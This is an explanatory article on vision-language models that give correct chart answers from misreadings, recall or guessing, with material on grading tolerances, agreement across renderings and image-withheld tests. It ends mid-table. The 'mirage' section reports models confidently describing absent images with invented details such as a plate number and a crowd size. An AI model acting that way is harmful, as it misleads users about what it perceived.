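# Right answers from wrong readings of data in AI-assisted quantitative analysis

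## How a wrong reading can give a right answer

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Economists, scientists and engineers use such models to read numbers from charts whose data they do not have. Researchers test this ability with chart question answering, in which the model receives a chart image and a question, and a grader compares its final answer with an answer key. The model's final-answer accuracy is the share of its answers that match the key.

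A model can give the correct answer without reading the chart correctly. It may have misread a value without changing the answer, stated a fact it learned in training, or guessed. These answers score the same as answers based on a correct reading, and they are harder to catch than wrong answers because a correct answer gives nobody a reason to go back to the chart.

A line chart shows one country's public debt as a percentage of its yearly output. The line is at 68 in 2019 and 71 in 2024. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 with a label at every ten, and the points have no value labels. The answer to "Did the debt ratio rise?" is yes, by 3 percentage points.

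### From the image to the answer

To answer from the chart, a model has to find the right line and the right two years, read the height of each point against the axis, compare the two values and state the result. The two values are intermediate reads, which are values or labels the model needs from the chart before it can work out the answer. In *ChartProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) divide the work into perception (seeing the marks and their relative sizes), grounding (tying each mark to its label and value) and simple reasoning (one operation, such as a difference or a ranking). They argue that a single overall score gives little insight into which of these failed. When they tested the skills separately on bar charts, InternVL-3.5-8B was weakest at perception, scoring 36.8 out of 100, compared with 53.5 for simple reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B was poor at both, scoring 15.2 for perception and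 12.6 for simple reasoning.

The model cuts the chart image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that it processes alongside the words of the question. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a chart 1,344 pixels square becomes a grid of 48 by 48 tokens. The model has no table of the chart's values, so it has to recover the value 68 from where a mark lies relative to the axis labels.

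Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, traced this process on very plain bar charts, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and InternVL3.5-8B each read about 97% of 5,932 values correctly. They altered the height of one bar, ran the model on the altered chart, and copied in parts of its internal state from a run on the original. They scored how far each copy restored the model's preference for the original value, with 1 meaning fully. Copying the region around the bar's top scored 0.78 for Qwen and 0.94 for InternVL, while copying the unchanged body of the bar scored 0.33 and 0.49. So these models can take a value from the place where the chart encodes it, at least on easy charts and on questions that both models answered correctly, the only ones traced. Both models did worse when Niu and colleagues changed the axis scale. Qwen got both versions of the chart right in only 72% of pairs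 and InternVL in 85%, against about 95% when a bar changed height.

### Why the grade falls on the last step

Grading the intermediate readings requires a reference answer, the answer counted as correct, for each one. Getting those answers requires the data behind the chart, which is often unavailable for real charts. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that much later work follows, uses charts from four websites. One of them, the Pew Research Center, provided only images, and it was the source of 1,303 of the 4,804 charts that have human-written questions. In a sample of 300 human-written questions, 76% required two or more mathematical or logical operations, but the grader checked only the final answer.

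More recent benchmarks still grade only the final answer, even where they have the material for stricter grading. For *Chartography*, Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026) had working professionals write 100 chart tasks, each with a walkthrough listing every value read off the chart and every calculation. The grading does not use the walkthroughs. An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, receives the question, the reference answer and the model's response, but not the chart, and scores only the last answer the model committed to. Withholding the chart is sensible, since a judge that saw it might substitute its own reading for the expert's. But because only the final answer is scored, a misreading does not affect the score when that answer is right. Garre and colleagues found that even in failed responses, one misread input in otherwise correct working is easy to miss.

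### The routes to a correct answer

When a model reads 68 and 71 and reports a rise, its answer is grounded, meaning that it depends on the evidence shown and changes correctly when that evidence changes.

Suppose instead that it reads 61 and 74. It still correctly reports that the ratio rose, but if asked for the size of the rise, it would answer 13 points instead of 3. If it reads 63 and 66, it gets the direction and size of the change right but both levels wrong.

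Whether a misreading makes the answer wrong depends on the question as much as on the error. If the model places the whole axis five points too low, it reads 68 and 71 as 63 and 66, but differences and rankings remain correct. If it takes the axis to run to 50 instead of 100, it reads 34 and 35.5, half the true values, but the growth rate of 4.4% is still correct. Treating a logarithmic axis as linear makes differences and growth rates wrong but preserves the order of the points. Errors can also cancel by chance. Readings of 61 and 78 are both far off, but their average, 69.5, is exactly right. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) distinguish these two kinds of case as robustness to the particular value misread and coincidence.

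A model can also answer from prior knowledge, which it learned in training and can state without looking at the chart. If the country is familiar, the model may recall that its debt grew between 2019 and 2024. A recalled fact may well be true, and then the answer is correct whatever the chart shows. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) compares responses to 24 chart questions before and after extra training. Before that training, the model answered 6 of them from printed labels or outside knowledge instead of the marks.

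The remaining possibility is a lucky guess, which *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a study of how models reason, defines as a correct answer with an invalid or irrelevant reasoning path. This definition fits the misread cases badly, because going from 63 and 66 to a rise of 3 is valid reasoning and only the inputs are wrong. A reviewer who checks the logic of such a response will find no error.

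### An identity for accuracy

Khanbayov and Kurban draw their charts by program, so they have an exact reference for every intermediate read. They sort questions into three groups: all reads right and the answer right, all reads right and the answer wrong, and at least one read wrong, whatever the answer. Since the group with a wrong read contains correct answers too, accuracy splits into two terms:

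final-answer accuracy = (share of questions with all reads right and the answer right) + (share with some read wrong and the answer right)

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, but the first misreads the data in 5 of those 70 and the second in 30. A benchmark that grades only final answers scores both at 70%. In Khanbayov and Kurban's tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B, every model reached more of its correct answers from wrong readings than from right ones.

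The identity holds by definition for any set of questions, and it does not show how the model reached its answer. Khanbayov and Kurban obtain the reads by asking for them in separate questions, so if a model can read 68 and 71 when asked but answered the original question from memory, its answer is still counted in the first term.

### What a 5% tolerance accepts

A reading counts as a misreading only if its error exceeds the grader's tolerance, which for numbers is usually 5% of the reference value. *PlotQA* (2019) adopted this tolerance because requiring an exact match is very strict for decimal values. Masry and colleagues later used it to allow for small inaccuracies in the software then used to extract data from chart images. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists ten chart benchmarks and models that use it.

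For the debt chart, the rule accepts any 2019 value from 64.6 to 71.4 and any 2024 value from about 67.5 to 74.5. It therefore rejects 61 but accepts 74, and it rejects both 63 and 66. The same 5% tolerance, applied to the rise, accepts only 2.85 to 3.15. A model that reads 68 and 72 is off by one point on one value, but it reports a rise of 4 and fails.

| Reads for 2019 and 2024 | Did it rise? | Change in points | Levels within 5%? |
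|---|---|---|---|
| 68 and 71 (the data) | Yes, correct | +3, correct | Both |
| 61 and 74 | Yes, correct | +13, wrong | Only 2024 |
| 63 and 66 | Yes, correct | +3, correct | Neither |
| 70 and 70 | No, wrong | 0, wrong | Both |
| 71 and 68 | No, wrong | −3, wrong | Both |

The last two rows show the opposite failure, where the readings pass but the answer fails. The row with 70 twice is realistic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PlotGround*, tested sixteen models on 1,119 values from figures in biology preprints and noticed that predictions tend to fall on the labelled ticks of the axis. In one chart a bar reached 4.99, visibly past the last label at 4, and eight of the sixteen models answered exactly 4. A model with that tendency would read both debt values as 70 and report no change.

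A tighter tolerance helps. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) found that people's estimates from unlabelled charts stay within 2% of the true value, and set its tolerance at 2%. At that level the accepted ranges for the two years no longer overlap, so two readings that pass always give the right direction, though the calculated rise could still be anywhere from 0.2 to 5.8 points. Tightening the tolerance from 5% to 2% lowers every model's score in PlotGround by between 11 and 24 percentage points. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, falls from 87.5% to 73.8%.

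No single percentage tolerance suits every question. *EvoChart* (2024) notes that under a 5% rule the years 1995 and 2008 count as a match, so a model could misdate the peak of the debt ratio by more than a decade and still pass. *ChartQAPro* (2025) therefore requires an exact match for years. Garre and colleagues let the expert who wrote each task set the accepted range. An answer read from their wind-speed map can be narrowed only to 140–150 miles per hour, while a child's growth chart with fine gridlines can be read to half a centimetre.

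### Chance level

A model can get the right answer without reading the data at all, by guessing. "Did the debt ratio rise or fall?" has two options, so a blind guess is right half the time. With four options the rate is one in four, and with an open numerical answer it is close to zero. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and picks evenly at random among *m* options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. A model that can answer only 20% of two-option questions without guessing therefore has an expected score of 60%, and about two thirds of its correct answers are guesses. To have the same expected score on four-option questions, it would need to answer about 47% of them without guessing.

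These figures assume that a guesser has no hints. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes how test-takers pick out the right choice from the list alone, for instance because it is the odd one out. If the options for the debt question were 3, 4, 5 and 60 points, anyone could rule out 60 and have a one-in-three chance of being right. In *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026), Duan, Jiang and colleagues found that changing only the order of the options made accuracy range from 67% to 79% in a pilot on 20 questions with Claude 4. They also added an "I'm not sure" choice so that the model did not have to guess.

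Questions with few options also hide misreads, even when the model isn't guessing. Suppose a model's reads scatter around the true values with a standard deviation of 4 points, independently for each year. On the debt chart, both of its reads then fall within the 5% tolerance only 38% of the time, yet it gets the direction right 70% of the time. At least 32 of every 70 correct answers therefore involve a misread. Four-option questions also hide misreads when the options are far apart. If the choices are 3, 13, 23 and 33 points, a model that reads 63 and 70 computes a rise of 7, picks 3 as the nearest option and gets full marks.

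### Kinds of misreading

Duan and colleagues give the most detailed account of the reading errors themselves. They put 53 multiple-choice questions, each in five option orders, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL, and asked for a short rationale with each answer. They then classified the 309 wrong answers among the 1,060 responses. Some models misinterpret colour, matching a map region to the legend's 4–6% band when it belongs to the 6–8% band. Some misread a value, reporting 40 for a mark level with 50. Others read the wrong mark, such as a neighbouring bar or segment, although they have understood the task. On the debt chart, the equivalent errors would be following another country's line, misjudging the height of a point, and reading 2018 instead of 2019.

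A wrong answer doesn't always start with misreading the data. When asked how many Asian countries had slower internet than South Korea, Claude put South Korea at 14.5 megabits per second and listed ten countries as slower, even though it put two of them at 16.8. Removing those two leaves eight, the correct answer, but Claude answered eleven.

Value misreadings can be direct or indirect. In a direct misreading, the model states the wrong number. In an indirect one, it states no number, and the misreading shows only if the model later draws a conclusion that the chart contradicts. An indirect misreading that leads to a correct conclusion therefore goes undetected. For example, a model could misread two values as 63 and 66 and write only that "the ratio rose by 3 points", which would be correct if the true values also differed by 3 points. Duan and colleagues coded only wrong answers, so their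 categories describe how models misread charts but cannot show how often a misreading lies behind the 751 correct answers.

### When someone reuses the numbers

An analyst rarely stops at learning that the debt ratio rose. Suppose she asks the model for the two values and puts them in a spreadsheet. If the model reads them as 61 and 74, the ratio appears to climb by 2.6 points a year instead of 0.6, and a straight-line projection for 2029 gives 87 instead of 74. If it reads them as 63 and 66, the pace is right but the values are too low. Under a fiscal rule that caps the ratio at 70, the country had broken the rule by 2024, but her spreadsheet shows it still under the cap in 2029. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning for scientific figures, where reading errors carry over into ratios and fitted parameters, so precision good enough for a rough look may not be good enough for reuse.

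A right answer reached through a misreading gives no assurance that the model will answer correctly on the next chart, or that the numbers behind the answer are right. The model that read 61 and 74 was seven points too low on the first value and three too high on the second. If it made the same errors on a chart where the ratio fell from 68 to 62, it would read 61 and 65 and report a rise.

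## Charts redrawn in many styles: counting correct answers that rest on a misread

Khanbayov and Kurban counted misreads with a dataset called *RENDEQ*, which starts from tables of invented numbers. A program computes the answer to a question from the table and records every value it used. The generator then draws the table eight times, changing the colours, fonts, gridlines, proportions and plotting software but not the data. All eight charts share the same question and answer.

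The charts come in seven families: bar, grouped bar, stacked bar, line, scatter, pie and charts with a logarithmic axis. The questions ask for a single value, a comparison, the highest or lowest item, the direction of a trend, or the result of a calculation. Each instance is one table with its question and its eight renderings. Khanbayov and Kurban generated three separate datasets, each with 50 instances per family, for a total of 1,050 instances per model. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B, three models from 2024 and early 2025 whose weights anyone can download.

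### The share of correct answers with a misread

Qwen2.5-VL-7B misread at least one value on 76.0% of the instances, Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 81.4% and InternVL2-8B on 83.7%. The final answer was still correct on more than half of those instances. Subtracting the share of instances a model read entirely correctly from its accuracy on a single rendering shows how much of that accuracy came with a misread.

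| Model | Accuracy | All reads right, answer right | Some read wrong, answer right | Share of correct answers with a misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 17.4% | 47.0% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1% | 12.0% | 45.1% | 79% |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3% | 8.9% | 47.4% | 84% |

Khanbayov and Kurban sort every instance into one of three groups, which should add up to 100%, but the totals are 98.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.5% for InternVL2-8B. Even if every missing instance were a correct answer with no misread, the share of correct answers that rest on a misread would fall only to 77% and 80% for those two models.

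How alarming this is depends on which values the models misread. One question in the dataset is which category in a bar chart has the highest value. The bars are South at 93.8, Site D at 92.8, Q4 at 82.5, Site C at 8.2 and Q3 at 5.3, so the answer is South. The program compares all five bars, so all five heights count as intermediate reads. Under the usual 5% rule, a model has to read Q3 to within about a quarter of a unit. If it reads 6 instead of 5.3, the instance goes into the misread group, even though Q3 is far too short for that error to affect the answer. The same rule is too loose for the two tallest bars, as it was for the two years on the debt chart. A model that reads South as 92 and Site D as 94 passes on both but gives the wrong answer.

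The number of reads also matters. A model that reads each bar correctly three times out of four, independently, reads all five bars correctly only 24% of the time. So a model can misread at least one bar in 76% of instances and still read most individual values correctly.

The published table does not split the counts by question type. When a question asks for a single value, misreading that value should make the answer wrong. Many of the correct answers in the misread group therefore probably come from questions about comparisons, highest and lowest items, and trends, where only the order matters. Some of these answers are sound, since a model that misreads Q3 and answers South still has all the information the question required.

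### How far to trust the reads

Misreads made correct answers less likely, but by less than one would expect if the models had worked from the recorded reads. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly on 72% of the instances where it got every read right and on 62% of those with a misread. The figures were 69% and 55% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 64% and 57% for InternVL2-8B. The gaps are small partly because many reads, like Q3, had no bearing on the answer, and because guessing helps on questions with two possible answers. The models may also have worked from values other than the recorded reads.

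Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that they never validated the separate query they used to obtain the reads. A model might list the right values in the wrong order, or look more carefully at a bar when the question is only about that bar. Niu and colleagues' result on plain bar charts gives some reason to suspect the query. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 97.6% accuracy there, and at that rate only about 12% of five-bar charts would contain a misread. Khanbayov and Kurban found misreads on 76% of instances with the same model.

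Harder charts probably account for much of the gap. Niu and colleagues used whole numbers, fixed layouts and no gridlines, while Khanbayov and Kurban's charts include pies, scatter plots, logarithmic axes and decimal values. Khanbayov and Kurban also ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B in a compressed form that stores each weight in 4 bits, which can reduce accuracy somewhat. The single-value questions would allow a direct check, because the original question and the separate query ask for the same number from the same chart. If a model answers only one of them correctly, the wording must be responsible, so the rate of these mismatches would roughly estimate the query's error rate.

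Because the data are invented, labels such as South and Site D refer to nothing real, so a model cannot have reached the correct answers by recalling prior knowledge. However, the percentages may not hold for published charts. Khanbayov and Kurban built a way to redraw tables from a public benchmark but did not use it to test this.

### Where the reading goes wrong inside a model

In a vision-language model, a network called the vision encoder processes the image, and a language model uses its output to write the answer. A misread could start in the encoder, in the language model, or in the transfer of information between them.

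*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) introduces FUGU, a test suite of 3,968 questions about 768 simple scatter plots. Each plot has 1 to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number positions. The questions ask how many points there are, where a point lies, how far apart two points are, which point is highest or lowest, and where the average lies. LLaMA-3.2 11B averaged 55% accuracy, LLaVA-OneVision 7B 55.7% and InternVL3 14B 69.3%. All three models always counted correctly when a plot had one point and never did when it had 16.

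The team then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal numbers. Probes on the vision encoder recovered the points' coordinates with 100% accuracy in all three models. Probes on the language model were less accurate. Their accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision, never reached the encoder's level in LLaMA-3.2, and stayed fairly high in InternVL3. The encoder had therefore captured the positions even when the model reported them wrongly, which suggests that the error arises in the handover from the encoder to the language model. This evidence is not conclusive, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

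Tartaglini and colleagues strengthened the case by giving the models the true coordinates and letting them continue from there. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially, but they gained little or got worse when they worked from their own lists of coordinates. LLaMA-3.2 listed coordinates with 91% accuracy on the simplest plots and 20% on the most crowded ones. InternVL3's performance changed little when it received the true values, because it already listed coordinates almost perfectly.

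In one example of these errors, a model misplaced three of eight points, giving the red star the coordinates of the red circle and the blue triangle those of the blue square. Asked in another case which point had the largest x-value, LLaMA-3.2 listed eight points with the x-values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, in that order, and named the correct point. FUGU places its points at random, so such a neat list was probably invented rather than read from the chart.

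Mixing up two series may have a different cause from misjudging a height. Niu and colleagues swapped the legend entries on bar charts and traced how two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, kept track of the right series. Copying in the legend region from the original chart restored the original answer almost fully, with scores of 0.97 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they then reset the model's internal state at the series name in the question, the scores fell to 0.54 and 0.70. Resetting the state at the bar itself had no effect. The models therefore link a colour to a name partly through the words of the question, so a model could measure a bar correctly and still report it under the wrong name. But the study traced only successful readings, so it did not observe that failure directly.

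### Questions about the overall pattern

Some questions do not require reading individual values. A person can see that a cloud of points slopes upwards without working out where any one of them lies. Tartaglini and colleagues tested models on such questions, using scatter plots with 16 to 128 points. The models had to judge whether a correlation was above or below 0.5, assign a point to one of two clusters, choose which of four types of curve fitted the data, or find an outlier.

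On these tasks the models never listed coordinates unprompted, and giving them the true coordinates made their answers worse. They still did reasonably well on some tasks. LLaMA-3.2 judged 75% of the correlations correctly and LLaVA-OneVision 69%, and InternVL3 chose the right cluster 91% of the time. On others they may have been guessing, since LLaMA-3.2 picked the right type of curve 26% of the time, about chance with four options.

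For questions about patterns, a misread of individual points is weak evidence against the answer. A model's answer that a line rises may still depend on the chart, even if the model cannot give the height of any point on the line. Khanbayov and Kurban's count would group that answer with lucky guesses.

Newer models read simple charts far better. On FUGU's position questions, GPT-5 scored 100% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99.6%, compared with 63.9% for LLaMA-3.2. Accurate reading did not guarantee correct answers, since GPT-5 got only 19.7% of the questions about averages right. Models also still misread difficult charts. Garre and colleagues found that the best of the models they tested in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 45.0% of their professional chart tasks correctly, and that failures were concentrated in visual perception. More reasoning effort raised the score in 11 of 12 model pairs, and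 the median gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points, but more reasoning cannot correct a value the model has misread. Khanbayov and Kurban tested none of these newer models, so the 73% to 84% range applies only to the three they ran.

### Agreement across renderings

Outside a test like this one, users don't have the reference answers, but they can show the model several versions of a chart and see whether its answer changes. Khanbayov and Kurban measure agreement as the share of the eight renderings for which the model gives its most common answer. If six of the eight answers are "South", agreement is 0.75. Numerical answers count as matching if they fall within a tolerance.

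Taking the most common answer across redrawn versions of a chart, or the median for numbers, raised accuracy from 64.4% to 70.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 57.1% to 62.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 56.3% to 62.4% for InternVL2-8B. Asking eight times about one unchanged image, with some randomness in the model's output, brought almost no gain, so the improvement comes from redrawing the chart. The method requires eight runs of the model per question.

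High agreement across renderings is evidence that an answer is right, but doesn't prove it. When a model gave the same answer for all eight renderings, that answer was right 90% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 86% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 92% for InternVL2-8B.

Redrawing a chart exposes only misreadings that depend on its appearance. Suppose a model reads a debt ratio of 68 as 61 in one style, 66 in another and 72 in a third. The disagreement reveals the error, and the median of many readings may be close to the true value. If the model reads 63 in every style, the readings agree perfectly and redrawing the chart more times leaves the median at 63. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026), Khanbayov and Kurban counted these consistent errors for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model answered wrongly with agreement of at least 0.75 on 97 of 900 instances (10.8%), mostly pie charts and arithmetic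 questions. Rewording the question as well as restyling the chart exposed none of the ten such errors they tried it on.

Agreement across renderings also measures only the answer. In the five-bar chart, a model could name South in all eight renderings while misreading Q3 in every one. It would deserve its perfect score, but the misread could not be detected from that score.

### How much agreement is enough

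The level of agreement that guarantees a correct answer depends on how widely a model's errors scatter. Let *p* be the probability of the correct answer across all possible renderings, and let *b* be the probability of the most common wrong answer. Khanbayov and Kurban call errors diffuse when no single wrong answer dominates, and measure this by

*L* = (1 − *p*)/*b*

which is the total probability of all wrong answers divided by that of the most common one. If two wrong answers are equally likely, *L* is 2. If the model always makes the same mistake, *L* is 1.

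If the most common answer overall is wrong, its probability is *b* = (1 − *p*)/*L*, which cannot exceed 1/*L*. So if *L* has a known minimum across all questions, any answer with a probability above 1 divided by that minimum must be correct. For example, if the minimum is 2, an answer that appears in more than half of all renderings must be correct.

Suppose a model reading the five-bar chart answers Site D in 50% of renderings, South in 25% and Q4 in 25%. The wrong answers add up to 0.75 and the largest is 0.5, so *L* is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.67. Site D wins the vote with 0.5 but falls below the threshold, so a user who applied the threshold would rightly refuse the answer. If the model instead answers Site D in 75% of renderings and South in the other 25%, *L* drops to 1 and the threshold rises to 1, so no level of agreement can guarantee anything.

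In the experiments, errors were closer to the second case than a user would like. Among questions where the answer was a category and the vote was wrong, the median *L* was 1.33 for both Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2-8B. The corresponding thresholds are 0.75 and 0.67. With eight renderings, at least seven must agree to exceed 0.75. Between 27% and 31% of these questions had an *L* of exactly 1.

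A threshold set at the median is not a safe rule either, because in many of the wrong votes the errors are more concentrated than that. Calculating *L* requires the correct answer, which the user does not have. A small sample also inflates the model's measured agreement. When the true probabilities of four answers are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the average agreement measured over eight renderings is 0.54.

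### Agreement compared with token probability

Another signal takes less compute because it needs only one run. As a model writes an answer, it assigns a probability to each token, and the average log probability serves as a measure of confidence. Khanbayov and Kurban compared the two signals by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

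| Model | Agreement over eight renderings | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.864 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.907 | 0.875 |

Agreement did better than token probability on two models, and the difference on Qwen2.5-VL-3B is too small to count. The ranking also varied with the type of chart. Agreement was clearly better on logarithmic axes (0.969 against 0.835), while token probability was clearly better on scatter plots and stacked bars. Scatter plots accounted for 150 of the 215 wrong votes for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and many of those errors were concentrated on one answer, where agreement is least useful. Combining the two signals beat token probability alone on every model, so each catches some errors that the other misses.

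Neither helps much when a model confidently repeats the same misread. Khanbayov and Kurban compared methods with each set to flag 14% of correct answers by mistake. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave mostly the same wrong answer across renderings of a chart, token probability flagged 26% of the errors, while redrawing the chart with changed data flagged 54%.

The comparison also depends on how much the renderings differ. Two renderings of the same data led to different answers 46% of the time when they came from different plotting programs, Matplotlib and Plotly, and 36% of the time when they came from the same one. Bar labels and bar direction had small effects. The effects of the other style changes, including tick spacing and the starting angle of a pie, were too small to tell from zero. Changing a chart's colours is therefore a weak way to check it.

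Khanbayov and Kurban learned this from a fault in their own software. A space in a folder name stopped Plotly from exporting images, and the generator silently drew every chart in Matplotlib instead. Without variation in the plotting program, agreement did worse than token probability on all three models. They noticed the fault only when they tried to measure the plotting program's effect and found that it never varied. The figures above come from the repaired version.

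### Training a model on its own consensus

If the most common answer is more accurate than a single answer, it could serve as a training label. The model answers eight renderings of a chart, and the majority answer becomes the target, so nobody has to supply a correct answer. Khanbayov and Kurban tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained it on 250 instances from five chart families and reserved 100 instances of pie charts and logarithmic axes for testing. They ran the procedure three times on one dataset and once on each of the other two.

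| Run | Trained families, single rendering | Trained families, majority of eight | Untrained families, single rendering | Untrained families, majority of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, first | −3.8 | −6.4 | −18.8 | −27.2 |
| Dataset 1, second | +0.6 | −4.4 | −10.5 | −18.8 |
| Dataset 1, third | +1.0 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −10.4 |
| Dataset 2 | −11.4 | −21.2 | −12.8 | −24.0 |
| Dataset 3 | −5.1 | −10.4 | −12.1 | −18.5 |

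The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Majority accuracy fell in all five runs on both groups of charts. Accuracy on a single rendering fell in all five runs on the untrained families and in three of five on the trained ones. On the untrained families, agreement rose in every run while both measures of accuracy fell.

The training target rewards the model for repeating its most common answer. This does no harm when the majority answer is right, but when it is wrong, the model learns the misread, and the variation in its answers that would have revealed the error disappears. The original majority answer was wrong most often on scatter plots, where single-rendering accuracy was between 20% and 32% before training. After training, accuracy fell to between 0% and 6% in two of the three datasets but hardly moved in the third, so how much damage training does depends heavily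 on the data.

Researchers have found the same mechanism outside charts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward, becomes more common and then wins the next vote by a larger margin. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that training on majority votes can help at first and then collapse.

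A related method does seem to work. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, also train on a model's consensus across altered inputs, and they report gains across nine benchmarks, including ChartQA. Their method restores the original weights before each new question, which may matter a great deal because a wrong consensus can then spoil only one answer. They also combine the model's outputs token by token instead of voting on finished answers. Khanbayov and Kurban did not try to replicate this method, and they tested only one model with one training setup, so the extent of the danger they identified remains unknown.

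Some of the loss on pie charts and logarithmic axes might have come from narrow training itself, regardless of the labels. Khoshnoodi and Bargal fine-tuned InternVL-3.5-8B on simple questions about bar charts, with correct answers computed from the code that drew each chart. On complex questions about pie charts, which it had never trained on, its score rose from 26.0 to between 34.6 and 40.9, depending on which skills the training covered. Khanbayov and Kurban used a different model and scoring, but this result makes narrow training alone a less likely explanation for the fall in accuracy they found.

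## Questions answered with the image withheld

Khanbayov and Kurban used invented data, so the models could not have recalled the answers. Models may recall answers about published images, so researchers use a blind test. They ask the same question without the image and count how often the model is still right. If a model correctly answers, without seeing the chart, that the debt ratio rose, it has recalled the fact, picked up a hint from the wording, or guessed.

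In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. They used six benchmarks, none of which consists of charts. MMMU-Pro has college-level questions in 30 subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME have questions about videos. VQA-RAD has yes-or-no questions about radiology images, MicroVQA has questions about microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM has expert medical questions with clinical images.

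For the blind runs, the team removed the images and changed nothing else. They still instructed the model to answer MicroVQA questions "based on the microscopy image" and did not tell it that the image was missing.

### Descriptions of missing images

The models often described the missing image without expressing any doubt, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. To measure how often this happens, they wrote 200 open-ended questions, such as which fracture is visible in an X-ray, across 20 categories and sent them without images. GPT-5 judged whether each response noted that the image was missing or expressed uncertainty. The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

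With no image provided, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked about the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. If a debt chart failed to upload, a model might return plausible figures instead of asking for the chart.

### Accuracy without the image

Asadi and colleagues summarise the blind test with a mirage-score:

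mirage-score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

Averaged over the six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top. For three models and three benchmarks, the team also published the number of questions each model answered correctly without the images, which gives exact scores.

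| Benchmark | Model | With image | Without image | Mirage-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 |
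| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 |

All nine blind accuracies are above chance, which is 20% on the first two benchmarks and 25% on MMMU-Pro. But the counts do not fully support the study's main claim that every model's blind accuracy exceeded its gain from the image. Gemini 3 Pro gained 36.7 points from the image on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM, more than its blind accuracy on either benchmark. The nine scores also average only 0.63, so either the models kept more of their accuracy without the image on the other benchmarks, or the counts come from a separate run.

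Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three models with the images and the least accurate without them. It may depend more on images, or it may decline to answer more often when they are missing. The counts fit either explanation, because refusals and wrong answers are both scored as incorrect.

Blind accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects and better in 5. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on patterns in the questions that it does not use when asked to guess, but they did not test this directly. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy. The prompts for all six benchmarks included the name, which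 an ordinary user's question would not.

### What the scores measure

Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly with the image and 35% without it. Its mirage-score is 0.58, which suggests that more than half of its performance came from the text. But guessing alone would get 25% right without the image, for a score of 0.42. Correcting for chance with the earlier formula gives the share of questions the model can answer without guessing, which is 47% with the image and 13% without it. The corrected score is 0.29, half the original.

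Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMM-Bench*, use a different measure, the visual reliance ratio:

visual reliance ratio = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the example, this ratio is 0.25/0.65, or 0.38. It divides the gain from the image by the largest possible gain, so it is 1 only if the model answers every question correctly with the image.

| With image | Without image | Mirage-score | Visual reliance ratio |
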